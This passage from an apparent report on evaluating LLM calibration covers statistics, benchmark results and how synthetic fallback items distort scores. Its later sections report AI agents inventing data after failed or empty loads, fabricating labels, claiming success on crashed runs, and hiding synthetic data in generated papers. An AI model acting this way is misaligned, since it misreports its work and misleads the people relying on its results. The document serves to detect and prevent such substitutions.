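where D_c is the sum of d_i − d̄ over the questions in group c. Deviations in the same direction add up before the squaring, so they count for more. If 200 questions come in 50 groups of four, and differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises from 0.014 to 0.022.

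Miller found that, in results from Anthropic's models, accounting for groups of questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. A bootstrap can account for groups by drawing whole groups instead of single questions, as the Python library *evalci* (2026) does. In the original SimpleQA, the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded should form one group.

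### Why repeated runs aren't enough

Language models answer differently from one run to the next, so testers often repeat a test and report the spread between runs. Because every run uses the same questions, this spread doesn't include the uncertainty from having few questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls that uncertainty *data noise* and the variation between runs *prediction noise*, and points out that running the same questions again can neither measure nor reduce data noise.

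Suppose that the variance of the per-question differences, 0.2² = 0.04, consists of 0.03 from the questions and 0.01 from run-to-run variation. The standard error after averaging K runs is

√( (0.03 + 0.01/K) / 200 ),

which is 0.0141 for one run, 0.0129 for three and 0.0122 for an unlimited number. But the standard deviation between runs is only √(0.01/200) = 0.007, so a tester who used it as the error bar would make the result look about twice as precise as it is. Treating three runs as 600 independent answers gives 0.008, which is also too small.

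Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make the runs agree. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can turn noise that averaging over runs would remove into variance between questions, which it can't remove. Suppose a model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of questions. At temperature 0, it gets each question always right or always wrong, so the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

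### How many questions and how many comparisons

Before running a test, the tester can work out how small a difference it could detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, a paired test needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² s² / δ²

independent questions. With s = 0.2:

| Questions | Standard error | Smallest difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
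| 200 | 0.014 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 (SimpleQA Verified) | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| 4,326 (SimpleQA) | 0.003 | 0.009 |

Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many questions.

A leaderboard of 15 models has 105 pairs to compare. If all 15 models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about five "significant" differences. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and found at least one false difference in 19% of the trials. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%.

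Mandujano Reyes compared six small models on 1,497 multiple-choice questions, where their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction, and three did afterwards. Under a second defensible method, one of those three narrowly missed the cutoff of 0.0033, with a p-value of 0.0034. With 105 pairs and a standard error of 0.014, a difference has to be at least about 0.05 to be significant after the correction. A tester who names a single comparison in advance doesn't need the correction.

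### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, shows how much these points matter. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories, and have kept them private so that developers can't train on them:

- **Spatial reasoning**, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole and turns the mug over.
- **High-precision mathematics**, where one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option.
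- **Word lookup**, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter in a Harry Potter novel.
- **Unknowable questions**, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day.

Only the word-lookup questions test recall of facts, and many refusals on those questions came from OpenAI and Google Gemini 2.5 models declining to reproduce copyrighted text, not from models being unsure of the answer. The overall score therefore mostly measures reasoning and the ability to recognize a guess, so a model could rank differently on SimpleQA.

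Each model answered every question three times at temperature 1 and stated a probability from 0 to 100. The first three columns are the published averages. Skill is the improvement over always stating a confidence equal to the model's accuracy, and the last column shows the gain over always declining to answer.

| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Skill | Accuracy − Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
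| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Human tester | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
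| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 | −0.03 | 0.33 |
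| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | −0.48 | 0.19 |

The error bars in the published table are standard deviations between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's is 0.001, which makes its score of 0.145 look exact to the third decimal place. If its per-question scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the uncertainty from having only 200 questions is about 14 times as large. By the same estimate, the test can't separate the top five entries, and GPT-5 Mini is borderline. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is clearly worse than all the others. A paired comparison would need the per-question scores, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues published only totals and averages.

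They also treat a low Brier score as good calibration, so they call Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model. GPT-5 Standard's ECE is lower by 0.002, which is far too little to matter. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tie with a Brier score of 0.103, but they differ more on the smoothed calibration error (smECE), with 0.059 for Claude and 0.115 for Gemini. Gemini matches Claude's Brier score despite worse calibration partly because it answers more questions correctly.

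The skill scores separate accuracy from the quality of the confidences. A constant confidence of 82.7% would have given Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview a Brier score of 0.143. Its stated confidences improve on that by only 28%, while the human's improve on a constant confidence by 50%. The human was better at telling which answers were right, but Gemini got more answers right and has the higher value in the last column. With 200 questions, the standard error of Gemini's skill score is roughly 0.1, so the gap in skill is suggestive but not certain.

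Five models have Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the expected score for blind guesses at 25% confidence. All five are still more useful than blind guessing when measured by accuracy minus Brier score, which is 0.25 − 0.1875, or about 0.06, for blind guessing. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gets 0.19 on this measure, though replacing all its confidences with 55% would cut its Brier score from 0.367 to 0.247.

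Models gave 25% confidence on the unknowable questions, the level for a pure guess, but they were right far more often than that. Some of the options were probably easier to guess than the question's author expected. If a model gives 25% confidence and is right half the time, the gap adds 0.25² = 0.0625 to its average Brier score in that category, so good guesses made the models look worse calibrated.

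The human tester was one volunteer, who answered all the questions with internet access and one minute for each. The reported accuracies are 88% on mathematics, 92% on spatial reasoning, 56% on word lookup and 28% on unknowable questions. With 50 questions in each category, that makes 132 right answers, or 66%, but the reported total is 70.5%, or 141, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. If the accuracy was 66% and the Brier score is correct, the skill score rises to 0.53, and the comparison with Gemini barely changes. One person's result can't represent people in general, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues' finding that two models beat the human depends on a difference of 0.002.

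The published table counts only non-refused responses for each model, but the method assigns each refusal a random option with 25% confidence, so it is unclear whether the scores include refusals. GPT-5 Nano refused most often, at 18.7%. If its Brier score of 0.133 excludes refusals, including them at an expected 0.1875 each would raise it to about 0.143.

### Training on mathematics and testing on facts

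Developers can also train a model to state better confidences. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The reward was the one that Damani and colleagues used, correctness minus the Brier penalty. The researchers then tested the model on SimpleQA without training it on any factual questions:

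| Model | Accuracy | smECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy − Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.762 | 0.561 | −0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.341 | 0.704 | −0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.436 | 0.556 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.327 | 0.664 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | 29.9% | 0.318 | 0.284 | 0.748 | 0.02 |
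| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 30.8% | 0.200 | 0.214 | 0.783 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.178 | 0.838 | 0.26 |

The researchers describe the small model's calibration error as on par with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. It matches Gemini's, but Grok's is a third lower and GPT-5's is less than a quarter as large. The small model and Gemini also reach the same error in different ways. As with Humanity's Last Exam, adding accuracy to calibration error gives a rough estimate of mean confidence. By that estimate, Gemini's mean confidence is nearly 100% and it is right about half the time, while the small model's is about 52% and it is right on one question in 17.

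Its Brier score is also poor for such low accuracy. Giving every answer a confidence of 50% would have scored 0.25, and giving every answer 5.8% would have scored 0.055. The negative value in the last column means that, averaged over all thresholds, a model that always declines would be more useful than this one.

The improvement in AUROC, from 0.561 to 0.704, is better evidence that the training worked. The model became much better at separating its few right answers from its wrong ones, despite learning no new facts, and its AUROC ended above those of both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The researchers conclude that a model can learn calibration separately from knowledge. The way the model ranked its answers by confidence supports this conclusion more than its confidence levels do, since it remained overconfident by about 46 points.

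They also tried stating a confidence threshold in the prompt and rewarding the model for declining to answer when its confidence was below it. The refusal rate barely changed with the threshold, much as Moon found with other small models. It worked better to have the model state its confidence and let software apply the threshold.

### Training without reference answers

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, published in October, adapt a model to a set of questions without showing it the answers. The method, test-time calibration learning, has these steps:

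1. Sample 32 responses to each question, each with an answer and a stated confidence.
2. Treat the most frequent answer as correct and reward responses that give it.
3. Use each answer's share of the responses as its target confidence, and penalize the squared difference between the stated confidence and that target.
4. Update the stored shares by only 1% after each pass through the questions, so that the model can't quickly reinforce its own mistakes.

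If 20 of the 32 responses give the same answer, the target confidence for that answer is 0.625. The first reward affects only the reasoning and the answer, and the second affects only the confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that using these shares as confidence targets substantially improved calibration. When they instead treated the most frequent answer as certainly right, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.847 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.330 for the full method.

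The error in the training objective is provably at most 2ε, where ε is the average distance between an answer's share of the model's responses and its true chance of being right. This guarantee is only useful if ε is small, and nothing in the method ensures that. If the model gives the same false answer every time, that answer's share is 1 and its chance of being right is 0.

These are the results on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified:

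| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Mean confidence, before and after | ECE, before and after | Brier score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4%, 2.4% | 0.927, 0.095 | 0.912, 0.081 | 0.875, 0.041 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.2%, 3.5% | 0.928, 0.387 | 0.906, 0.352 | 0.886, 0.184 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2%, 5.8% | 0.846, 0.278 | 0.812, 0.219 | 0.719, 0.111 |

Qwen3-4B's final Brier score is less than half the best score on ConfidenceBench, but the model is wrong on 97.6% of the questions. A constant confidence of 2.4% would have scored 0.023, so the model's skill score is about −0.75. Still, training lowered its confidence from 93% to 10%, and because its answers are nearly always wrong, this makes it much less likely to mislead a user.

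Confidence can also fall too far. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 36.9% to 50.2%, while its mean confidence dropped from 0.857 to 0.169. Its ECE improved from 0.451 to 0.335, but the remaining error is almost all underconfidence. The ECE alone doesn't show that the model went from overconfident to underconfident.

Some of the published figures conflict. For Qwen3-4B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, mean confidence after training is 0.420 and accuracy is 10.6%, a gap of 0.31. The reported ECE is only 0.155, but ECE can't be smaller than that gap if both are computed on the same answers. The SimpleQA figures are consistent with each other.

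Zhang and colleagues also tested how well calibration learned on mathematics carries over to factual questions. Training on mathematics problems with Damani and colleagues' reward cut Qwen3-4B's ECE on SimpleQA from 0.912 to 0.623, and Qwen3-8B's from 0.906 to 0.768. Adapting the same models to the SimpleQA questions then brought both ECEs below 0.28. In both training studies, learning on mathematics helped with factual questions but left the models heavily overconfident.

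Zhang and colleagues scored the adapted models on the same questions the models were trained on. The training didn't include the reference answers, but the scores still don't show how well the models would handle new questions. Measuring that requires adapting a model on one set of questions and scoring it on another. Leaderboards should also list such models separately from those that were given each question only once.

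### Size, reasoning effort and model generation

**Larger models** usually have lower calibration error, but often only because they are right more often. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) compares models of several sizes on science questions and TruthfulQA. Accuracy rose with size and the ECE fell, while the median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00. Most of the improvement on Humanity's Last Exam also came from higher accuracy. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 started with the same mean confidence, 0.93, although both got nearly everything wrong.

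In ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that the larger model in a generation consistently had the better Brier score. In each pair of Claude models, the larger one also had the higher skill score, which measures how much a model's confidences add to its accuracy. But GPT-5 Mini and Nano, which are smaller than GPT-5, had higher skill scores than GPT-5 Low and about the same as GPT-5 High. Size therefore predicts the Brier score better than it predicts the skill score.

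**Reasoning effort** has no consistent effect across studies. GPT-5 High, Standard and Low are the same model with different effort settings. Low had the worst Brier score, at 0.141, but High did no better than Standard. The 0.024 difference between Low and Standard is less than two standard errors if the per-question differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), models estimated quantities such as health statistics and gave ranges that were supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it no more than 44% of the time for any combination of model and effort, and more effort helped some models and hurt others.

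The clearest gain on factual questions is Claude Sonnet 4.5's on SimpleQA, though this is one model in one study. Thinking before answering cut the model's smECE from 0.318 to 0.200 and its Brier score from 0.284 to 0.214, while raising its accuracy by less than one point. Even when a model reasons, its stated confidence can reflect how committed it is to its answer more than whether the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds this in four reasoning models on tests that include SimpleQA.

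**Newer generations** of Anthropic's models improved steadily. From Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 to 4.6, the Brier score on ConfidenceBench fell from 0.251 to 0.183 to 0.145, and the skill score rose from −0.03 to 0.11 to 0.32, so the gains came from better confidence estimates as well as higher accuracy. Opus followed the same pattern. Google's larger model also improved, from no skill for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a skill score of 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as evidence that newer models aren't always better calibrated, because it did worse than the 2.5 generation. But they had no older Flash-Lite to compare it with, so the cause may be the type of model rather than its generation.

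Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly and GPT-5 did well on both SimpleQA and ConfidenceBench. Gemini's confidences were nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones on SimpleQA, with an AUROC of 0.556, and had no skill on ConfidenceBench. GPT-5 was the only model in the SimpleQA table with a clearly positive skill score, 0.28. But a correction fitted on one test may not suit another. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral*, the best constant for rescaling Qwen2.5-7B's confidences was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Dividing the log-odds of a 90% confidence by 0.97 raises the confidence to about 91%, while dividing by 8.94 lowers it to 56%.

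All these models are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models that now do well on AA-Omniscience, so their scores don't show how well calibrated today's best models are. Developers' comparisons of newer models don't always measure calibration either. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, slightly fewer than half of the additional answers were right. These results describe when the model answers, but to measure its calibration, a tester would still have to ask how confident it is in each answer.

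## How synthetic fallback items enter an evaluation

*Synthetic fallback items* are generated or hard-coded questions, answers or labels that a test program uses in place of ones it could not load. A score computed with them is not based entirely on the benchmark named beside it, which breaks an assumption behind the comparisons so far.

Fallback items are questions that a program substitutes when it fails to load a benchmark, while still reporting the score under that benchmark's name. They can be synthetic or genuine, and not every synthetic item is a fallback. For *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah invented a task in which a model has to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. They wanted material that no model could have seen in training, and they disclose that it is synthetic. The same puzzles would be fallback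 items if a program inserted them after failing to load SimpleQA and still printed "SimpleQA accuracy". So would "What is the capital of France?", although it is a genuine question with a true answer.

### From a failed download to an ordinary score

Here is a loader with a fallback, in pseudocode:

```
def load_questions():
    try:
        rows = read(download("simpleqa.csv"))
        return [(row["question"], row["answer"]) for row in rows]
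    except any error:
        return [("What is the capital of France?", "Paris"),
                ("Who wrote Hamlet?", "William Shakespeare"),
                ("What is the chemical symbol for gold?", "Au")]
```

If code under `try` raises an error, the program jumps to `except` instead of stopping. This can happen because the server is down and the download fails, or because someone has renamed the "question" column to "problem" and the line after the download fails. The program then continues with three easy questions and prints ordinary scores, because none of the later steps depend on where the questions came from. Printing the number of questions would reveal the problem, but many programs don't do this.

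A stricter loader has no `except`, so an error ends the run:

```
def load_questions():
    file = download("simpleqa.csv")
    if checksum(file) != PINNED_CHECKSUM:
        stop("this is not the pinned version of the file")
    rows = read(file)
    if count(rows) != 4326:
        stop("wrong number of questions")
    return [(row["question"], row["answer"]) for row in rows]
```

The count catches mistakes in reading the file that the checksum misses, such as a parser that stops halfway at a stray quotation mark.

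Developers have ordinary reasons for writing code that falls back to synthetic items. On a shopping site, a default picture is better than an error page, and someone building a test program offline needs a few questions to run it on. In an evaluation, however, a fallback can lead to a false score being published in a paper, which is worse than losing an hour to a crash.

Fallbacks that replace only some of the items are harder to notice. If the `try` is inside the loop over questions, the program replaces only the rows it can't read, and the total is still 4,326. A program can also load every question correctly and then assign a label of 0 whenever the grader doesn't respond. A cache can make any of these errors permanent. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that received only part of a climate record and saved it under the full date range, so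 later requests got the shortened file as if it were complete. Similarly, a loader that caches its three built-in questions as "simpleqa" would keep returning them even after the server came back.

### Cases in automated research

The documented cases below come from AI systems that automate research in general, not from hallucination tests. They show how such substitutions happen, but not how common they are in tests of factual accuracy.

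The closest match to the pseudocode comes from earth science. Kuznetsov and colleagues list 28 incidents from four systems their group built to find and analyse data. When downloads failed, agents filled variables with random numbers and gave them names like those of climate model output. One run did this after every route to a cloud archive had failed, the last at a payment page. Early versions also made up climate averages and lookup tables, reported them with high confidence, and cited real datasets as their source. The group has since banned synthetic fallbacks. A tool that can't reach its source must now explicitly report the failure and name what is missing, and a program checks the agents' code and blocks results filled in from a random-number generator. The researchers chose the incidents as illustrations and warn against inferring rates from them.

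Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) tested this behaviour under controlled conditions in *SciIntegrity-Bench*. They gave seven models 33 research tasks that nobody could complete honestly, along with tools for running code and the option to quit with an explanation. In three of the tasks, the data file was empty, and the models invented data in all 21 runs.

One of these files contained nine column names and no rows. Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows of machine sensor readings. It gave a bearing temperature of 62.3 °C, named four machines that weren't in the file, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. It didn't disclose that the data was invented. A loader that checks only for errors will also accept a file like this, because an empty table is readable.

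Human annotators classed seven of the 21 runs as misconduct and ten more as flawed. They did not count the other four as problems, even though the models had invented data in those runs too. The published problem rate of 81% is therefore lower than the substitution rate of 100%.

Yang and colleagues also tested a prompt without the pressure to complete the task. Undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models generated synthetic data as often as before. A tester who has an AI agent write the test program therefore can't rely on instructions alone to prevent the substitution. The tasks were designed as traps, and newer models may behave differently, so the 100% figure isn't an estimate for everyday work.

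A program can also keep the real data and invent only the labels. *GenoMAS* (Liu, Li and Wang, 2025) describes a team of AI agents that looks for links between genes and diseases. In one atherosclerosis dataset, the agents couldn't tell which samples came from patients with the disease. Their code picked 40% of the samples at random as cases and assigned everyone a random gender and a random age between 40 and 80. It then linked these labels to the real gene measurements. In a calibration test, the equivalent would be pairing real SimpleQA questions and answers with random correctness labels.

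Reading the code would have exposed the problem, because one of its comments contains the plan to "create a synthetic trait column". Running the code again would only have produced the same labels, since it used a fixed random seed. Liu and colleagues call such cases rare and propose a hard block on synthetic labels as future work. The system's reported success rate of 98.8% counts every analysis that ran without errors and saved a result, whether or not the result was correct.

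In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 30 attempts by AI agents to reproduce well-known machine-learning results and found a similar gap between running and being right. The execution rate was 93%, but 17 of the 30 attempts involved at least one shortcut. The most common shortcut, in 16 attempts, was leaving part of the experiment undone, so the 17 is not a count of attempts that used synthetic data.

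Two of the 17 resemble fallbacks. In one, the agent couldn't download the trained weights of PEGASUS, a text-summarization model, so it trained the model from scratch on a small sample, which made the comparison with other models meaningless. In the other, all nine runs on a set of simulated control tasks crashed, but the report still claimed success on those tasks, based on results from CartPole, a much simpler pole-balancing task. This is much like reporting a SimpleQA score based on far easier questions, such as what the capital of France is.

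### When the score looks normal

The experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how hard it can be to detect a substitution from the score. They secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels in their shape-sequence dataset, then gave the dataset and a script for loading it to two systems that write research papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. A model that learned the hidden rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%, respectively, so any score well above that had to be wrong.

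Each system did 20 runs. Seven of the 40 used synthetic data or only part of the real dataset:

| System | Data used | Highest plausible accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Synthetic | 70% | 66.0% |
| Agent Laboratory | Part of the dataset | 70% | 71.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Synthetic or part of the dataset | 80% | 80.3%, 100%, 100% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Synthetic or part of the dataset | 70% | 97.5%, 100% |

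Four of the seven scores are impossible for a legitimate run on the real test set. The 66.0% is plausible, and only an inspection of the run showed that the data was synthetic. A benchmark like SimpleQA, which has no planted wrong labels, has no known limit below 100%, so even the four extreme scores would be possible there in principle.

Neither Agent Laboratory paper disclosed the change of data, and some of The AI Scientist v2's papers didn't either. The real data was available and nothing had failed to load, so these changes weren't strictly fallbacks, and a loader that stops on errors would not have prevented them. The reason recorded in the log for Agent Laboratory's synthetic run was faster training or prototyping.

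Reviewers who see only the finished paper have difficulty finding such problems. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for four other faults, including leaked test data and selective reporting. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% when it also had the code and logs. They recommend that journals and conferences require code and logs for AI-generated research.

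### Loading the right file

Stopping the run when a step fails is the simplest safeguard. It would have prevented the random climate data and the PEGASUS comparison, which both began with a failed download. It doesn't catch an empty file or a label that an agent invents without triggering an error.

The stop also has to depend on the data itself. The auditing framework that Yu and colleagues built has a step that looks for authentic datasets and blocks the creation of synthetic ones. In strict mode, the program raises an error unless the agent's output contains a marker that the data is ready. An agent that wrongly reports success would pass this check, whereas counting the rows in the file doesn't rely on the agent's report.

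A *checksum* is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. The tester records the checksum and the benchmark version once, and the program checks the file against the checksum at the start of every run. Kuznetsov and colleagues want every dataset to come with a checksum and an explicit version, never an implied "latest". This check would have rejected the empty sensor file, the shortened climate record and any generated dataset, however realistic. It also stops the run when the benchmark's makers correct a reference answer, which is useful because scores before and after the correction aren't strictly comparable.

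The recorded checksum has to come from a good copy. If the tester computed it from an incomplete first download, the program will accept the same bad file every time. A matching checksum also doesn't prove that the program used the whole file. Agent Laboratory's run on part of the dataset could have passed this check.

Comparing the number of items with the published number would have caught that run, the empty file and the three built-in questions. It's best to count both after loading and after grading, because questions can go missing in between. Counting can't detect a replacement set of the right size, and an agent that can invent 2,400 sensor readings can also invent 4,326 questions.

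Readers can sometimes do a rough version of this check from the published results. With n questions, accuracy is always a multiple of 1/n. If every model in a table scores 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, the test probably had five questions, regardless of which benchmark the heading names.

### Tracing each item to its source

A checksum and a count won't reveal that a program loaded the right file and then replaced a few rows. To detect that, the results need a record of where each question, reference answer and label came from. In a calibration test, each row can store the benchmark's name and version, the question's row number in the original file, and the grader's reply. Labels without a grader's reply are then easy to find. Such a record would also have exposed the random atherosclerosis labels, because no patient information supported them. Checking the gene measurements would not have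 helped, since those were real.

A program that invents a question can also invent a row number, so the scoring program should reopen the pinned file, look up each row number, and reject any result whose question or reference answer doesn't match. If an AI agent writes or repairs the test program, this check belongs in a separate program that the agent can't edit. Otherwise the agent could remove the check to get the test running.

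Printing a few items for a person to read takes almost no effort and would immediately expose the three built-in questions. The sample should be random, because the first few rows may be fine. If a share f of the items are fallbacks, the chance that a random sample of k items includes at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − f)^k.

Printing sample items works best for catching crude fallbacks that replace the whole set. Printing 20 items has an 88% chance of showing at least one fallback if a tenth of the questions are fallbacks, but only an 18% chance if one in a hundred is. The reader also has to recognize the fallback. Questions about France and gold stand out among SimpleQA's obscure ones, but random ages between 40 and 80 look like the ages of real heart patients.

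It also helps to search the code for words like "synthetic", "dummy", "mock", "placeholder" and "random", which often appear near a fallback, as they did in the atherosclerosis case. Many matches will be harmless, since programs also use random numbers to shuffle questions or compute bootstrap intervals.

### Keeping smoke tests out of the results

A *smoke test* is a short run that checks whether a program works at all. Made-up questions are fine for this purpose, and a few of them can reveal a bug before the program makes thousands of model calls. They become a problem when their results are stored with the real ones. If the smoke test writes five rows to a results folder and the scoring program later reads every file in that folder, those rows count towards the published score, even though no download failed.

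The framework by Yu and colleagues first runs a smoke test on 5 to 10 samples to check data paths and memory, then starts the main experiment as a separate step. Testers can do the same by using a separate command and folder for the smoke test and having the scoring program reject any file from it.

If the file with the final results is missing, this framework searches the logs and saved files for the numbers. This can recover the results of a long run, but if the main experiment crashed early, the last accuracy in the log could come from the smoke test. Each logged score should therefore include the stage name and the number of items.

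Kuznetsov and colleagues propose that data services send a *delivery manifest* with every file, stating what the user requested, what arrived and what was dropped. A test program can print a similar record above its scores:

```
Benchmark:                   SimpleQA, original version
Checksum:                    matches pinned value
Questions published:         4326
Questions loaded:            4326
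Questions answered:          4326
Answers graded:              4319
Grader failures, left out:   7
Items from other sources:    0
```

In this invented example, the grader failed on seven answers, and the program left them out instead of making up labels. The program should calculate every line from the data, because a zero typed into the template would still be printed after a fallback.

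## What synthetic items do to the scores

When a test program mixes fallback items with real questions, each score it prints combines the results from both. This can make a model look better or worse, depending on what the fallback items are and how the program grades them.

### Fifty easy items among 200

Suppose a program loads 150 real questions and fills another 50 places with easy synthetic ones, such as "What is the capital of France?" The model answers 60 of the real questions correctly and gives all 150 answers a confidence of 80%. It answers all 50 synthetic questions correctly, with a confidence of 98% on each.

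| Measure | 150 real questions | All 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Wrong-answer rate | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Mean confidence | 0.80 | 0.845 |
| Calibration gap | +0.40 | +0.295 |
| ECE | 0.40 | 0.305 |
| Brier score | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Skill score | −0.67 | −0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Every figure except mean confidence improves, even though the model hasn't changed. The wrong-answer rate falls by a quarter, so a developer comparing this run with an earlier, intact one could report fewer hallucinations.

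Accuracy, the wrong-answer rate, the calibration gap and the Brier score are all averages over items. If a share f of the items are fallbacks, each of these follows the same rule:

measured score = (1 − f) × score on real questions + f × score on fallback items.

Here the fallback share f is 0.25 and a right answer at 98% confidence scores 0.0004, so the Brier score is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.0004 = 0.30. The expected calibration error (ECE) follows the rule only because the real and fallback answers fall into different bins. If the model had also answered the fallback items with 80% confidence, all 200 answers would share a bin with an accuracy of 0.55, and the ECE would be 0.25 instead of the 0.35 that the rule predicts.

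AUROC behaves differently because it compares pairs of answers. The 110 right answers and 90 wrong ones make 9,900 pairs. In 4,500 of them, the right answer is to an easy item and has the higher confidence. The other 5,400 pairs are ties between real questions, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (4,500 + 2,700) / 9,900 = 0.73, even though the model's confidences on the real questions carry no information about which answers are right. Another model with an AUROC of 0.65 on the real questions would rank below this one.

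*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), a study of language models' reasoning, splits a pooled AUROC into two parts:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups,

where λ is the share of right-wrong pairs whose two answers come from the same group. In the example, λ is 5,400 / 9,900 = 0.55, the AUROC within groups is 0.50 and the AUROC between them is 1. The effect can be larger. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a predictor that knew only how hard each task was had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and an AUROC within tasks of exactly 0.5. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can even reverse the order of two methods.

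Error bars don't reveal the problem either. The standard error of the blended Brier score is 0.022, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.34 and excludes the score of 0.40 on the real items. The interval accounts only for chance variation in drawing questions from a single source, but these items came from two.

### When only one model's run falls back

Suppose model A has a Brier score of 0.22 on the real questions and model B has 0.18, so B is better. The tester runs them on different days, and the download fails for part of A's run. A quarter of A's items are now easy synthetic ones with scores near 0, which lowers its Brier score to about 0.75 × 0.22 = 0.165 and ranks it above B. This happens whenever synthetic items make up more than about 18% of A's run.

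If both runs had used the same fallback items, the scores would have been 0.165 and 0.135. The order would be right, but the gap would shrink from 0.04 to 0.03, making a real difference harder to detect.

A paired comparison can expose a fallback in one run if the program matches the two models' results by question text, because 50 of the first model's 200 rows would then have no match. Matching by row number would pair those rows with unrelated questions and hide the problem.

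### Substitutions that make a model look worse

Invented labels can worsen a good model's score, as wrong reference answers do. A calibrated model that gives every answer a 95% probability has an expected Brier score of 0.0475. If the grader fails on 5% of the answers and the program labels them all 0, the expected score nearly doubles to 0.090.

Questions about things that don't exist can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose the 50 fallback items ask about invented bookshops and the model in the first example refuses to answer any of them. Accuracy over all 200 items falls from 0.40 to 0.30 if the program counts the refusals as abstentions, but rises to 0.55 if it counts them as correct. The wrong-answer rate drops to 0.45 either way.

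### Testing with invented entities

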